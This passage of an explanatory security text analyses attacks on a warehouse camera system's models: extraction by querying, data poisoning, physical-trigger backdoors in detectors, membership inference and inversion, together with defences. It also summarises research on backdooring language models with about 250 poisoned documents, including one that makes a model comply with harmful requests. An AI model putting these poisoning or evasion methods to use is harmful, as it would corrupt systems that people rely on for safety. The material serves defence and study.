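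If the attacker sees only the label, each answer shows whether *z* is positive or negative. The attacker can take two inputs with different labels, test the point halfway between them, and repeat this with the half that contains the change. After 20 queries, they have located the change to within a millionth of the distance between the two inputs. The boundary is a flat plane, so three such points determine it, and about 60 queries are enough to copy every label. Hiding the score means the attacker needs 15 times as many queries, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

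*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* credits Tramèr and colleagues (2016) with showing that many commercial services revealed enough information, such as confidence values, for attackers to copy simple models efficiently.

The number of queries needed to copy larger models varies widely across the attacks collected in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026). One attack copied a small network for handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. When the network also returned gradients, which show how strongly each pixel affected the answer, ten queries were enough. For a network that sorts small colour photographs, an attack that used scores and gradients reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for an earlier method. The dock's system should therefore not show outsiders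 heat maps that explain its decisions, since these may contain the same information as gradients.

Labels alone can also be enough to reconstruct a network's parameters. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes an attack that did this for networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. The attack searches for points where the boundary between two labels bends, because a bend shows that one of the network's units has switched on or off. For networks with six hidden layers, it used 400,000 of these points, each of which takes many queries to find. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

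The result shows that a network can be copied even when its scores are hidden, but it poses little immediate danger to the dock. The largest of these networks had about 14,000 parameters, while a practical object detector has millions. The attacker also had to know the network's architecture and be able to send it any numbers at high precision. If the dock's server accepts only video signed by its cameras, an attacker has to hold pictures up to a lens, which is far less precise. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that depth also helps, because some units in deeper networks switch so rarely that the number of queries needed grows exponentially.

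An attacker who only wants a useful imitation doesn't need the exact parameters, and hiding the scores may not help at all against this kind of attack. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test on a model that classifies images of tissue. The attackers queried it with unrelated pictures and trained one copy on the scores and another on the labels alone. The copy trained on labels was slightly more accurate, at 40.15% against 37.06%. (A table in the same survey gives 36.32% for labels and 34.69% for scores.) Both copies were much less accurate than the original, which scored 85.72%, so the test doesn't show that either attack would produce a good substitute.

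Hiding scores at the dock is still worthwhile, if only to hinder evasion attacks like the one by Li and colleagues, but the developer shouldn't rely on it to keep the model secret.

*Rate limits*, which cap the number of queries in a given time, work better against large attacks than small ones. At one query a second, 1,000 queries take 17 minutes, 2.5 million take 29 days and 20 million take 231 days. But a camera normally sends 30 frames a second, and at that rate 20 million queries take less than eight days. A competitor who buys the system can run it at full speed without looking unusual, and one who uses a cloud service can spread the queries over several accounts. Zhao and colleagues list other defences, such as monitoring for suspicious queries and slightly altering the answers, and warn that protection can reduce service quality.

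*Watermarking* a model means training it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs. If a rival's model gives the same odd answers, the developer has evidence of copying. If there are 20 secret inputs and an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of giving each planted answer, the chance that it gives all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰, provided the matches are independent. The watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it may not carry over to the copy, which learns only from the model's answers to the attacker's questions.

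### Missing alarms and automatic actions

Silence from the dock can mean that nothing is happening or that a burglar has cut the server's power. To help the guard tell these apart, the server can send a signed status message every ten seconds, numbered in sequence so that nobody can replay an old one. If the guard's screen shows a warning after three missing messages, the warning will appear about half a minute after the power is cut.

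Too many alarms can be as harmful as none. If a guard needs three minutes to check an alarm, they can handle 20 an hour, so an attacker who triggers 30 in an hour leaves ten unchecked. The system can combine repeated alarms from the same place into one, but it should not cap the total, because a burglar could use up the limit at one bay and then enter through another.

Errors matter more when the system acts on an inference without a person checking it first. Suppose a face match unlocks the dock door, 200 people without permission pass the camera each day, and the model wrongly matches one in 1,000 of them. The door will unlock for one of these people about once every five days. Requiring a badge as well would stop most of them, because a badge reader doesn't make the same mistakes as the face-recognition model.

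Designers also have to decide what happens when inferences stop or arrive late. If they stop, a driverless forklift should stop too, but people must still be able to open a fire exit from inside. A forklift moving at two metres a second will have travelled four metres by the time a "lane clear" message is two seconds old, so each message needs an expiry time. The forklift should also have a bumper switch that cuts the motor directly, regardless of the model's output.

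A human check makes most sense for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as locking the doors with people inside. The guard who approves the action needs to see the camera frame as well as the label, since approving "intruder, bay 2" without a picture adds almost no protection. A guard who has to approve a hundred requests in a shift will probably stop looking closely.

Other models can't observe the dock directly. If the head-office model receives only "intruder", it has to treat doubtful and confirmed detections alike. The dock's server should also send the detection's confidence score, the model version and whether a guard has confirmed the alarm. The connection should be encrypted so that outsiders can't read the score. The cloud service needs the same information before it uses an alarm as a training label, because otherwise the model's mistakes could become training examples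 for the next version.

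## How can training data be corrupted, and what prevents it?

A false alarm that becomes a training label can accidentally cause errors in the dock's next model. An attacker can cause the same kind of error on purpose, and this may be more useful to them than fooling a camera once, because the damage lasts until the developer retrains the model on clean data.

### Five ways into the training set

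An intruder who controls one camera can send altered frames, which the camera signs and the warehouse uploads at the end of the month. Even if staff discover the intrusion and repair the camera before then, the altered frames stay in the archive unless somebody removes them.

The developer's original examples may come from a purchased or scraped dataset. Large public image collections are often lists of web addresses, so each buyer has to download the pictures again. In *split-view poisoning*, an attacker buys expired addresses on the list and puts different pictures there. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, about $1,000 often buys enough addresses for an effective attack, and $60 was enough for one collection. In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker changes data just before it is collected. For example, Wikipedia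 publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, leaving no time for anyone to correct them. Up to 6.5% of Wikipedia may be exposed to this attack. The warehouse would have a similar weakness if it always uploaded footage from the last day of the month.

A careless labeller makes scattered mistakes, which the correct labels mostly outweigh, but a dishonest one can concentrate wrong labels on one kind of image, for example by marking every person with a yellow umbrella as a forklift. If 20 people split 10,000 frames equally, each controls the labels for 500.

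Someone with access to the cloud service's storage can do the same without being a labeller. The labels are probably the easiest target because they take up little space and the cameras' signatures don't cover them.

The last route is footage recorded after deployment, and it needs no access at all.

### How a passer-by contributes

Anyone who walks past the dock's cameras can contribute training data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list the dataset as "not present" in a deployed system, although they also include collecting data for retraining in the deployment stage. An analyst who relied on their summary table could miss this route into the training data.

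How much a passer-by can add to the training set depends on how the cloud service chooses frames. If it picks its 10,000 at random from the month's 156 million, an accomplice who wants 100 pictures of a yellow umbrella in the set has to keep one in view of a camera for about 14 hours, or half an hour a day. The accomplice could do this by leaving an umbrella against the fence.

But most random frames show an empty dock, so a sensible developer would favour unusual scenes and the model's mistakes, which makes the attack easier. If the service takes ten frames from each false alarm, the accomplice only has to cause ten false alarms.

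The accomplice may also influence the labels. For example, the accomplice walks past at night with a yellow umbrella, the alarm sounds, and the guard finds a harmless pedestrian and marks the alarm as false. If the service turns that mark into the label "no person", the next model learns not to detect people with yellow umbrellas. The service should therefore label what is in the picture and record separately whether the alarm was useful.

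### False labels, correct labels and hidden triggers

In *label-flipping*, the attacker changes the labels but not the images. Flipping labels at random makes the model worse in general, whereas flipping only the labels of people at bay 2 can make it unreliable at that bay alone.

A backdoor usually combines a false label with a trigger in the picture. The training software adjusts the model to reduce its total error, which now has two parts:

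total error = error on clean pictures with correct labels + error on triggered pictures with false labels

The model can reduce both parts at once by learning to recognise the trigger. It then behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary testing may find nothing wrong.

A passer-by needs a clean-label attack. Object detectors are vulnerable to a particularly simple one, which *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) attributes to earlier work by Cheng and colleagues. The attacker puts the trigger in the background, away from any object to be detected. The labeller correctly draws no box around it, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. When a person later carries the trigger, the model may fail to detect them. At the dock, an attacker could use umbrellas left on empty ground as triggers.

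### How many poisoned examples are enough?

Very few poisoned pictures can be enough to corrupt a model when the trigger is obvious and the attacker controls the labels. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1,281,167 small photographs in 1,000 categories. They put a black square in the middle of some photographs, changed the labels of those photographs to one chosen category and trained a model. Then they added the square to new pictures and counted how often the model assigned them to that category.

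| Poisoned pictures | Share of the dataset | Success with a 16 × 16 pixel square | Success with a single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0025% | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 0.01% | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| 384 | 0.03% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 1,281 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 67.4% |
| 3,843 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 80.9% |

The large square covers a sixteenth of the picture, so a labeller would notice it. The single pixel is much harder to see, but it needed about 40 times as many poisoned pictures to reach a similar success rate. An attacker therefore has to choose between a conspicuous trigger in a few pictures and a subtle one in many.

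It matters a great deal whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned examples. A share of 0.0025% of the dock's 10,000 frames would be a quarter of one frame, whereas an attacker could easily add 32 frames.

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from text models. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), the largest experiment of this kind up to then. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a backdoored model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

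The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, including with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

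This does not show that 250 pictures would be enough to poison a camera's model. Anthropic says the main result is about simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Pictures may behave similarly, since Wang and Feizi observed that the same share of poison did less damage in a smaller dataset. But they did not test this directly by keeping the number of poisoned pictures fixed while varying the size of the dataset.

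The text result also weakens the common advice, which NSA gives, to outnumber a small amount of poison with clean examples. For text models, this apparently does little if the poison stays in the training data. Further training on clean text alone did slowly weaken a backdoor. The dock's monthly retraining might do the same, but only if the service leaves the poisoned month's frames out of later training sets.

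### Backdoors in object detectors

Detectors are harder to backdoor than models that give one label to a whole picture, because they must find objects at any position and size. Dunnett and colleagues compared several attacks on three detectors trained with COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The table shows results for attacks meant to make any object with the trigger disappear from the detector's output. Each cell gives the share of these objects that disappeared, followed by the detector's average precision (its score out of 100) on normal pictures.

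| Detector | Score without an attack | Triggers in the background, correct labels | Boxes removed from the labels | Attacker controls training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 55.2%, score 35.5 | 35.1%, score 37.3 | 97.0%, score 38.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 61.9%, score 35.1 | 39.7%, score 36.6 | 98.5%, score 36.1 |
| DINO | 50.4 | 79.9%, score 38.5 | 97.4%, score 38.0 | 97.6%, score 44.4 |

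Their own attack, in the last column, adds a penalty to the training error that grows without limit as the detector becomes more confident about the true category of an object carrying the trigger. An attacker needs control of the training software to do this, which a dishonest cloud service would have but a passer-by wouldn't.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning the data alone is unreliable. That fits two of the detectors better than the third, DINO, for which removing boxes made 97.4% of triggered objects disappear. But it also lowered DINO's normal accuracy by 12 points, which any reasonable test should reveal. The clean-label result is more worrying for the dock, because an attack that hides a burglar in more than half the frames, though unreliable, might be enough to defeat an alarm that requires several detections in a row.

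Attacks meant to change an object's category can look more successful than they are. In an older attack that only altered the data, the detectors gave more than 99% of triggered objects the attacker's chosen label, but they still detected 45–76% of them under the correct label too. The detectors would often label a burglar with a yellow umbrella at the dock as both a forklift and a person, so the alarm would still sound.

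A trigger can also fail when its position or size changes. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures with a square in the top left corner. The trigger worked up to 87% of the time at the same size and position, but noticeably less often when resized. In a related test with smaller squares, it worked only about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions in the picture.

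For their own attack, Liu and colleagues photographed an ordinary mug from several angles and pasted it into training pictures at many sizes and positions. They report that this improved the attack's effectiveness across positions by about 71% without reducing normal accuracy. A mug is also less conspicuous than a coloured square, because it wouldn't look out of place on a loading dock.

Triggers edited into pictures tend to work less well in front of a real camera, as *CIS-BA* (2025) notes, so some attackers poison datasets with photographs of physical triggers instead. Researchers have used T-shirts, basketballs, stickers and traffic cones. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, partly because a sticker affects every passing vehicle and someone has to return to remove it. The accomplice at the dock gets realistic poisoned images without extra work, because the warehouse's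 own cameras photograph the umbrella in the right light and at the right distances and angle.

Beyond camera pictures, *Safety in Embodied AI* describes backdoors in detectors that locate objects in three dimensions and in software that labels lidar points. At the dock, how well a second sensor protects against poisoning would depend on how the service trains the models. A separate thermal model trained on clean data should still detect a person with an umbrella. But if the service labels only the camera picture and copies the label to the thermal reading from the same moment, one false label corrupts both. A model that fuses the sensors early might also learn to give the umbrella more weight than the thermal reading.

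### Checks from the source to the finished model

The cloud service can check the data at each step between collection and release. Each check leaves a gap, and some gaps are large.

| Check | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Source checks | Unknown suppliers; web pictures that have changed since their listing | A staged scene in front of a genuine camera |
| A hash of each dataset version | Any later change, even to one label | Poison that was there when the service computed the hash |
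| A signature on each version | Changes by anyone without the key | Bad data that an authorised person signs |
| Read-only access during training | Attempts by the training software to alter the stored dataset | Earlier changes, or altered copies in memory |
| Labelling records | One labeller's unusual pattern of answers | Clean-label attacks |
| A dataset bill of materials | Which models used a source that later proves bad | Poison that nobody suspects; false entries |
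| A reserved reference set | A general loss of accuracy | A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the set |

The hash and signature should cover the frames, the labels and the list of frames the service chose. NSA recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version, and that the history be kept in a log nobody can rewrite. If somebody permanently crops a frame, the cropped version becomes a new entry. The service verifies the signature again just before training and stops if the check fails. For scraped pictures, whoever compiles the list should include a hash of each picture, which would expose most split-view poisoning.

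Training software often temporarily flips or crops pictures to add variety. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that it can do this in memory, so read-only access is still enough.

A labelling record lists who labelled each frame, when, with which tool and under which instructions. A second person can then check a random sample. If 50 of 10,000 frames have false labels, a check of 200 frames has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Checking 1,000 frames raises the chance to over 99% and takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds a frame. If the checker finds a false label, the service can review everything else by the same labeller. These checks don't detect clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct.

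A *dataset bill of materials* lists what went into a training set and which models were trained on it. For the dock, it would name each camera and recording period, any purchased collections, the hash of each version, the labelling records and every model trained on the result. It is most useful after an incident. If the warehouse learns in June that an intruder controlled the lane camera for two weeks in March, the list shows which models to withdraw and which frames to leave out of the next one. It also needs to include any ready-made model the developer started from, because that model may have been poisoned by a dataset the developer has never seen.

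If the service erases footage after 30 days, it can keep the hashes to show which footage it used, but nobody can re-examine the frames for poisoned data.

The *reserved reference set* contains carefully checked examples that the developer never uses for training. The service tests each retrained model on this set, compares the result with the previous model's, and keeps the previous model in case the new one fails. The set should come from a separate recording session and have independently checked labels. Otherwise the same accomplice could appear in both the training footage and the test.

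A backdoor can easily pass this test. If none of the 100 people in the reference footage carries a yellow umbrella, the umbrella backdoor won't affect the result. Dunnett and colleagues' attack lowered the normal accuracy of two of the three detectors by only about one point, which a small test could easily miss. Adding ordinary objects such as umbrellas, mugs and traffic cones to the reference footage would help, but nobody can film every possible trigger. The footage also becomes less useful as the dock changes, for example when the warehouse installs new lights.

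### A defence with a proof

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) accept that some poisoned data may get into the training set and prove a limit on its effect. Their method has three steps.

1. A fixed rule computes a number from each training example, including its label. Dividing this number by *k* leaves a remainder, which assigns the example to one of *k* groups. No example belongs to two groups, and adding or removing one never moves another.
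2. The developer trains one model on each group. The procedure must always produce the same model from the same examples, so the software sorts them and fixes its random choices in advance.
3. To classify a new picture, the system runs all *k* models and returns the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

Suppose the dock uses 250 models to decide what is in a picture, and 170 vote "person", 70 "forklift" and 10 "empty". "Person" leads by 100 votes.

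Inserting or deleting one training example changes one group, and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from "person" to "forklift", which shrinks the lead by two because "person" loses a vote and "forklift" gains one. After 50 such changes, the vote is tied at 120 to 120.

The tie rule now decides. If "person" comes first in the list, it still wins, and the attacker needs a 51st change. If "forklift" comes first, the 50th change is enough, so the result is safe only against 49. In general, the number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the answer is

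*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

where *n*₁ is the winner's number of votes, *n*₂ is the rival's, and *t* is 0 if the winner comes first in the list and 1 if the rival does. The brackets mean rounding down. With several rivals, the smallest *r* counts. "Empty" trails by 160 votes here, so it doesn't matter.

Altering a picture or label counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered example may land in a different group. The lead of 100 votes therefore protects against at most 25 altered examples, or 24 if the rival wins ties. The proof doesn't depend on what the poison looks like or how clever the attacker is. It also covers backdoors, provided the clean models would have resisted the trigger.

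This defence reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. These are Levine and Feizi's results for three standard sets of pictures. The "proven limit" is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test pictures are still correctly classified and provably safe.

| Training pictures | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
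| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small colour photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small colour photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models allows a larger lead in principle, but for photographs and traffic signs it made the individual models so weak that the proven limit fell.

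On the million-picture dataset, Wang and Feizi found that using 16 models reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 18.3%. They made each model smaller to limit computation. Total training time fell from 5.3 to 2.9 hours, but classifying the 50,000 test pictures took roughly six to eight times as long as with one model. With 50 full-sized models, the dock's server would have to run a model 3,000 times a second to keep up with two cameras.

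With 16 models, the proof can cover at most eight insertions, but the method often helps against more. The large-square backdoor with 32 poisoned pictures succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% against a single model. This extra protection runs out quickly, and with 384 poisoned pictures the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time.

This guarantee would be hard to get at the dock. An attacker who controls the lane camera might insert 500 frames. Guaranteeing an answer despite those frames would take at least 1,000 models, each trained on about ten frames, and all of them would have to agree. The proof also covers only models that give each picture one label, so it could protect the dock's second model, which classifies regions of the frame, but not the first, which has to find the person.

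Later variants help in some cases. If the pictures are trustworthy but the labels may not be, every model can learn from all the pictures and only its own group's labels. With 400 models, this version reached 95.8% accuracy on traffic signs and a proven limit of 176 flipped labels, which makes it a plausible defence against a dishonest labeller. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general guarantee by using each example in several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, Deep Partition Aggregation with the most data-efficient learning method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain.

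*Temporal Aggregation*, which groups training examples by collection time, seems the best fit for camera footage. In a simple version, the dock would have 30 models, each trained on one day's frames. If 25 vote "person" and 5 vote "forklift", an attacker has to corrupt at least ten days to change the answer, however many frames they add each day. An accomplice who comes for one night can do little, but a driver who delivers every day could still affect all 30 models.

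### Finding poison, and hiding it

The easiest way to look for poisoned data is to search for outliers, examples that differ sharply from the rest. This works best against crude attacks, because poisoned examples that rely on something ordinary, such as an umbrella on a rainy day, don't stand out. Removing everything unusual would also remove the rare scenes that the model most needs to learn. Another method runs a trusted older model on the new frames and flags those where its output differs from the label. This can expose flipped labels but not clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct.

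Some methods examine the finished detector instead. Dunnett and colleagues describe one that changes the background around an object and measures the detector's confidence score. The score normally varies with the background, so a steady score suggests that the object carries a trigger. Other methods search for a small change to an object that reliably makes the detector fail, since that change might be the trigger. Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. Dunnett and colleagues found only one repair method specifically for object detectors, and it works on two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN but not on other designs.

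Attackers can adapt to most of these defenses. *CIS-BA* mentions triggers that are imperceptible in the image and others made of a combination of objects. A search for one small patch would probably miss a backdoor that needs both an umbrella and a trolley. An attacker who controls training could also add evasion of a known detection method to the training objective, as Dunnett and colleagues did with their penalty.

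An attacker can also avoid detection by corrupting the data slowly. NSA advises operators that a gradual decline in performance is more likely to be *drift*, a natural change in what the sensors record, and that an abrupt decline is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an accomplice who adds a few umbrella pictures a month for a year would cause either a gradual decline that looks like drift or no visible decline, because a backdoor need not reduce ordinary performance.

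### Poisoned updates from other sites

In federated learning, each site sends the coordinator only its changes to the model's parameters, not its footage. A dishonest site can poison its own data or send a harmful change directly.

When several sites train a model together by plain averaging of their proposed updates, one site can push a parameter to any value by sending a large enough number. Suppose 19 of 20 warehouses propose raising a parameter by 0.01, and the twentieth proposes raising it by 2. The average increase is about 0.11, eleven times what the honest warehouses proposed.

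The coordinator can cap the size of each change. With a cap of 0.02, the average in this example would be 0.0105. The coordinator can also use the median, or middle value, which stays at 0.01. Neither method stops a site whose changes look normal in size but build up a backdoor over many rounds. Honest sites also differ from one another, so a median may discard what the model learned about people in the dark at the only warehouse with a night shift.

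Signatures show which site sent a change, and protected hardware can help show that the site ran the agreed training software. Neither reveals whether somebody left umbrellas in front of the site's cameras. The coordinator can't inspect the footage, so it should test the combined model on its own reference set before sending the model back to all 20 sites.

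## How can training data leak, and what keeps it confidential?

Federated learning keeps each site's footage away from the coordinator, but the dock sends pictures of its drivers to a cloud service every month, where strangers view and label them. Somebody could copy those pictures, or learn about the people in them by studying the trained model, even though the model contains no pictures.

### Stolen files and curious labellers

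Copying files takes no knowledge of machine learning, so it is probably the bigger risk. The two cameras record about 3.2 terabytes of compressed video in 30 days, but the service trains on only 10,000 frames, which total 3 gigabytes at 300 kilobytes each. If the dock's server chose those frames and uploaded nothing else, a thief at the cloud service would find about a thousandth as much material. Collecting and keeping only what the task needs is called *data minimisation*.

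Most of the other precautions are ordinary computer security. NSA advises organisations to sort data by sensitivity, limit access accordingly, encrypt the data in storage, in transit and during processing, and erase drives before reusing them. One of the erasure methods it lists, cryptographic erasure, destroys the encryption key instead of the data. If the service encrypts each month's footage with a separate key, destroying the March key makes every encrypted copy of March's footage unreadable, including forgotten backups.

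Overly broad access is harder to notice than a break-in because nobody has to bypass security controls. An engineer who starts the training software doesn't need permission to open the training images, and a contractor's account should stop working when the contract ends.

Labellers need to see the pictures, so they can leak them. In 2020, contract workers in Venezuela who were labelling images from test versions of iRobot's robot vacuum cleaners posted some of them in online groups, including pictures taken inside people's homes. Splitting the dock's 10,000 frames among 20 labellers limits each to 500. The service can also block downloads, hide the site's name and the time, and show only the part of the frame that needs a label, but it can't stop somebody from photographing the screen. Having a second person check the labels helps to catch false ones and so protects against poisoning, but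 it slightly weakens confidentiality because one more person sees the footage.

### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

A model usually gives higher confidence scores to its training examples than to new ones, because training adjusted its parameters to reduce the error on those examples. The simplest membership inference attack guesses that any example with a high enough score was in the training set.

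In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that tries to identify which pictures a model was trained on. The model sorts small photographs into ten categories. Half of the test pictures were training examples, and the attack guessed correctly about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be training examples, only 48% were, slightly fewer than random guessing would find. Some pictures are easy, and a model gives them high scores whether or not it has trained on them.

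Average accuracy can also hide a dangerous attack. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first fully exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is useless.

Carlini and colleagues therefore measure an attack's *true-positive rate*, the share of training examples it correctly flags, at a very low *false-positive rate*, the share of other pictures it wrongly flags. Their method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), adjusts for how difficult each picture is. To test one picture of a driver, the attacker would do the following.

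1. Train many models on similar data, half of them with the driver's picture and half without it.
2. Record each model's confidence *p* in the correct label and convert it to *φ* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which makes the values in each group follow roughly a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the picture and another to the models trained without it.
4. Query the real model and calculate how much more likely its value of *φ* is under the first curve than under the second.

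Suppose the first curve is centred at 4 and the second at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the real model's confidence is 99.3%, *φ* is about 5, which is one standard deviation from the first centre and three from the second. The ratio is therefore e^(−1/2)/e^(−9/2) = e⁴, or about 55. The attacker flags the picture if the ratio exceeds a threshold set high enough to keep false positives rare.

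The table compares three attacks on two sets of small photographs. "Found" is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | 10 categories: accuracy | 10 categories: found | 100 categories: accuracy | 100 categories: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| An older attack on unusual pictures only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

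The older attack has the worst accuracy of the three, yet it finds training examples that the simple threshold misses.

### How much better training helps

These attacks work best on an overfitted model, one that has partly memorised its examples. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the LiRA experiments on models trained with standard measures against overfitting, such as rotating and recolouring the training pictures. They then tried *transfer learning*, in which the developer starts from a model already trained on a large public collection. The table gives the true-positive rate of the strongest variant of the attack, again at 0.1% false positives, with the model's accuracy on new pictures in brackets.

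| Training pictures | Basic training | Measures against overfitting | Those measures and transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 categories | 10.3% (93.6%) | 3.5% (94.1%) | 0.8% (97.0%) |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 15.8% (69.3%) | 3.1% (68.2%) | 2.4% (83.6%) |
| Traffic signs | 0.3% (98.7%) | – | 0.2% (98.9%) |

Privacy and accuracy mostly improved together, so this is the obvious first defence for the dock's developer. Random guessing would find 0.1%, so the traffic-sign models leaked very little.

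Even these figures are too favourable to the attacker, because they assume a threshold tuned on the real model's own training data. Jebreel and Sánchez also set the threshold using only the attacker's models. When one in ten candidates was a training example and the ten-category model had protection against overfitting, 91% of the pictures that LiRA flagged were training examples. Transfer learning lowered this to 71%.

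At the dock, far fewer than one in ten frames are training examples. Suppose an attacker obtained all 156 million frames from one month and wanted to know which 10,000 the service had used for training. An attack that finds 0.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 80 training frames and 156,000 others.

### From one picture to one person

An attacker is more likely to want to know whether a particular driver is in the training data at all, and several pictures of that person provide more evidence than one. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, trained 180 face-recognition models to measure this. Training on a person's pictures makes that person's face templates (the lists of numbers that represent a face) more alike. If several new pictures of a driver produce unusually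 similar templates, the driver may have been in the training set.

The number of people in the training set mattered most. Öztürk and Marcel combined four measures of similarity and calculated how often a randomly chosen person from the training set would score higher than a randomly chosen outsider, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was at least 0.99 with 1,000 or 10,000 people in the training set, 0.85–0.92 with 50,000, and 0.68–0.80 with 100,000. A developer who trained a recogniser only on a few hundred warehouse workers would probably expose nearly all of them. The models trained on 1,000 people were also the worst at recognising faces, which is another reason to avoid them.

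This measure is also an average, so it doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. Differences in how people are photographed can easily inflate it. When Öztürk and Marcel compared training faces with outsiders photographed from the side, the change of pose alone could raise the result by 0.26, more than the 0.21 above chance that came from training on 100,000 people. An auditor at the dock would therefore need pictures of drivers and outsiders from the same cameras.

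Models that aren't built for face recognition can also leak training data. *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification* (2022) used the similarity between pairs of pictures to infer which pictures had been used to train models that recognise the same pedestrian in different images.

### Is membership inference a serious threat?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue that membership inference attacks are weak, and that developers who treat them as the main measure of privacy give up accuracy for too little in return. They count an attack as a real threat only if it works on an accurate model that isn't overfitted, is right about at least 95% of the pictures it flags, needs only reasonable resources and discloses something sensitive. They find that existing attacks don't meet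 all of these conditions in realistic circumstances. All three also co-wrote the paper on the new LiRA tests with a fourth researcher, so the review and the experiments aren't independent.

Their cost condition seems too strict. They rate any attack that trains two or more extra models as high-cost, and LiRA used 256. But Carlini and colleagues needed only six minutes to train each LiRA model on small photographs, or about 26 hours in total on one machine. Training 256 copies of a full object detector would take far longer.

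The condition about sensitivity is stronger. Being in a training set often reveals nothing sensitive, and Jebreel and colleagues point out that if the set covers a whole population, everybody already knows who is in it. They accept that membership can be sensitive when the context is, as with records from an addiction clinic. Camera footage always has a context, because it shows that someone was in a particular place. Knowing that a driver is in the dock's March training set reveals that the driver was at the dock in March, which is probably not sensitive, but the same inference from a camera in a clinic's waiting room would be.

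For the dock, stolen files deserve more attention than membership inference. Membership inference can still test whether a model has memorised its examples, but passing the test is weak evidence that the training data is safe. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) shows that a defence can completely leak one person's training example and still pass the standard tests, including those that report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, because they average results across examples.

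### Reconstructing a picture

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to try to recover what somebody looks like. In the simplest form, the attacker starts with random pixels and repeatedly changes them to raise the model's score for a category. Carlini and colleagues note that inversion recovers the general features of a category, whereas *training data extraction* recovers individual examples. The result of inversion therefore depends on what the category contains. Inverting "person" in the dock's detector would give a vague human shape that matches no particular person, but inverting "employee 214" in a model with a separate category for each worker could give a likeness of that worker.

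Data from the middle of a model can reveal more. A camera may run the first layers of a model and send only the resulting numbers, called features, to the cloud. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes an attack that recovered recognisable pictures from features after as many as 42 layers, without any real training data. The attack divides the network into shallow blocks and reverses them one at a time. The recovered pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.83 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 29 brightness levels out of 255. This image quality is poor but may be enough to recognise a face. The warehouse should therefore encrypt stored or transmitted features as carefully as the pictures.

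### A mathematical limit on what a model reveals

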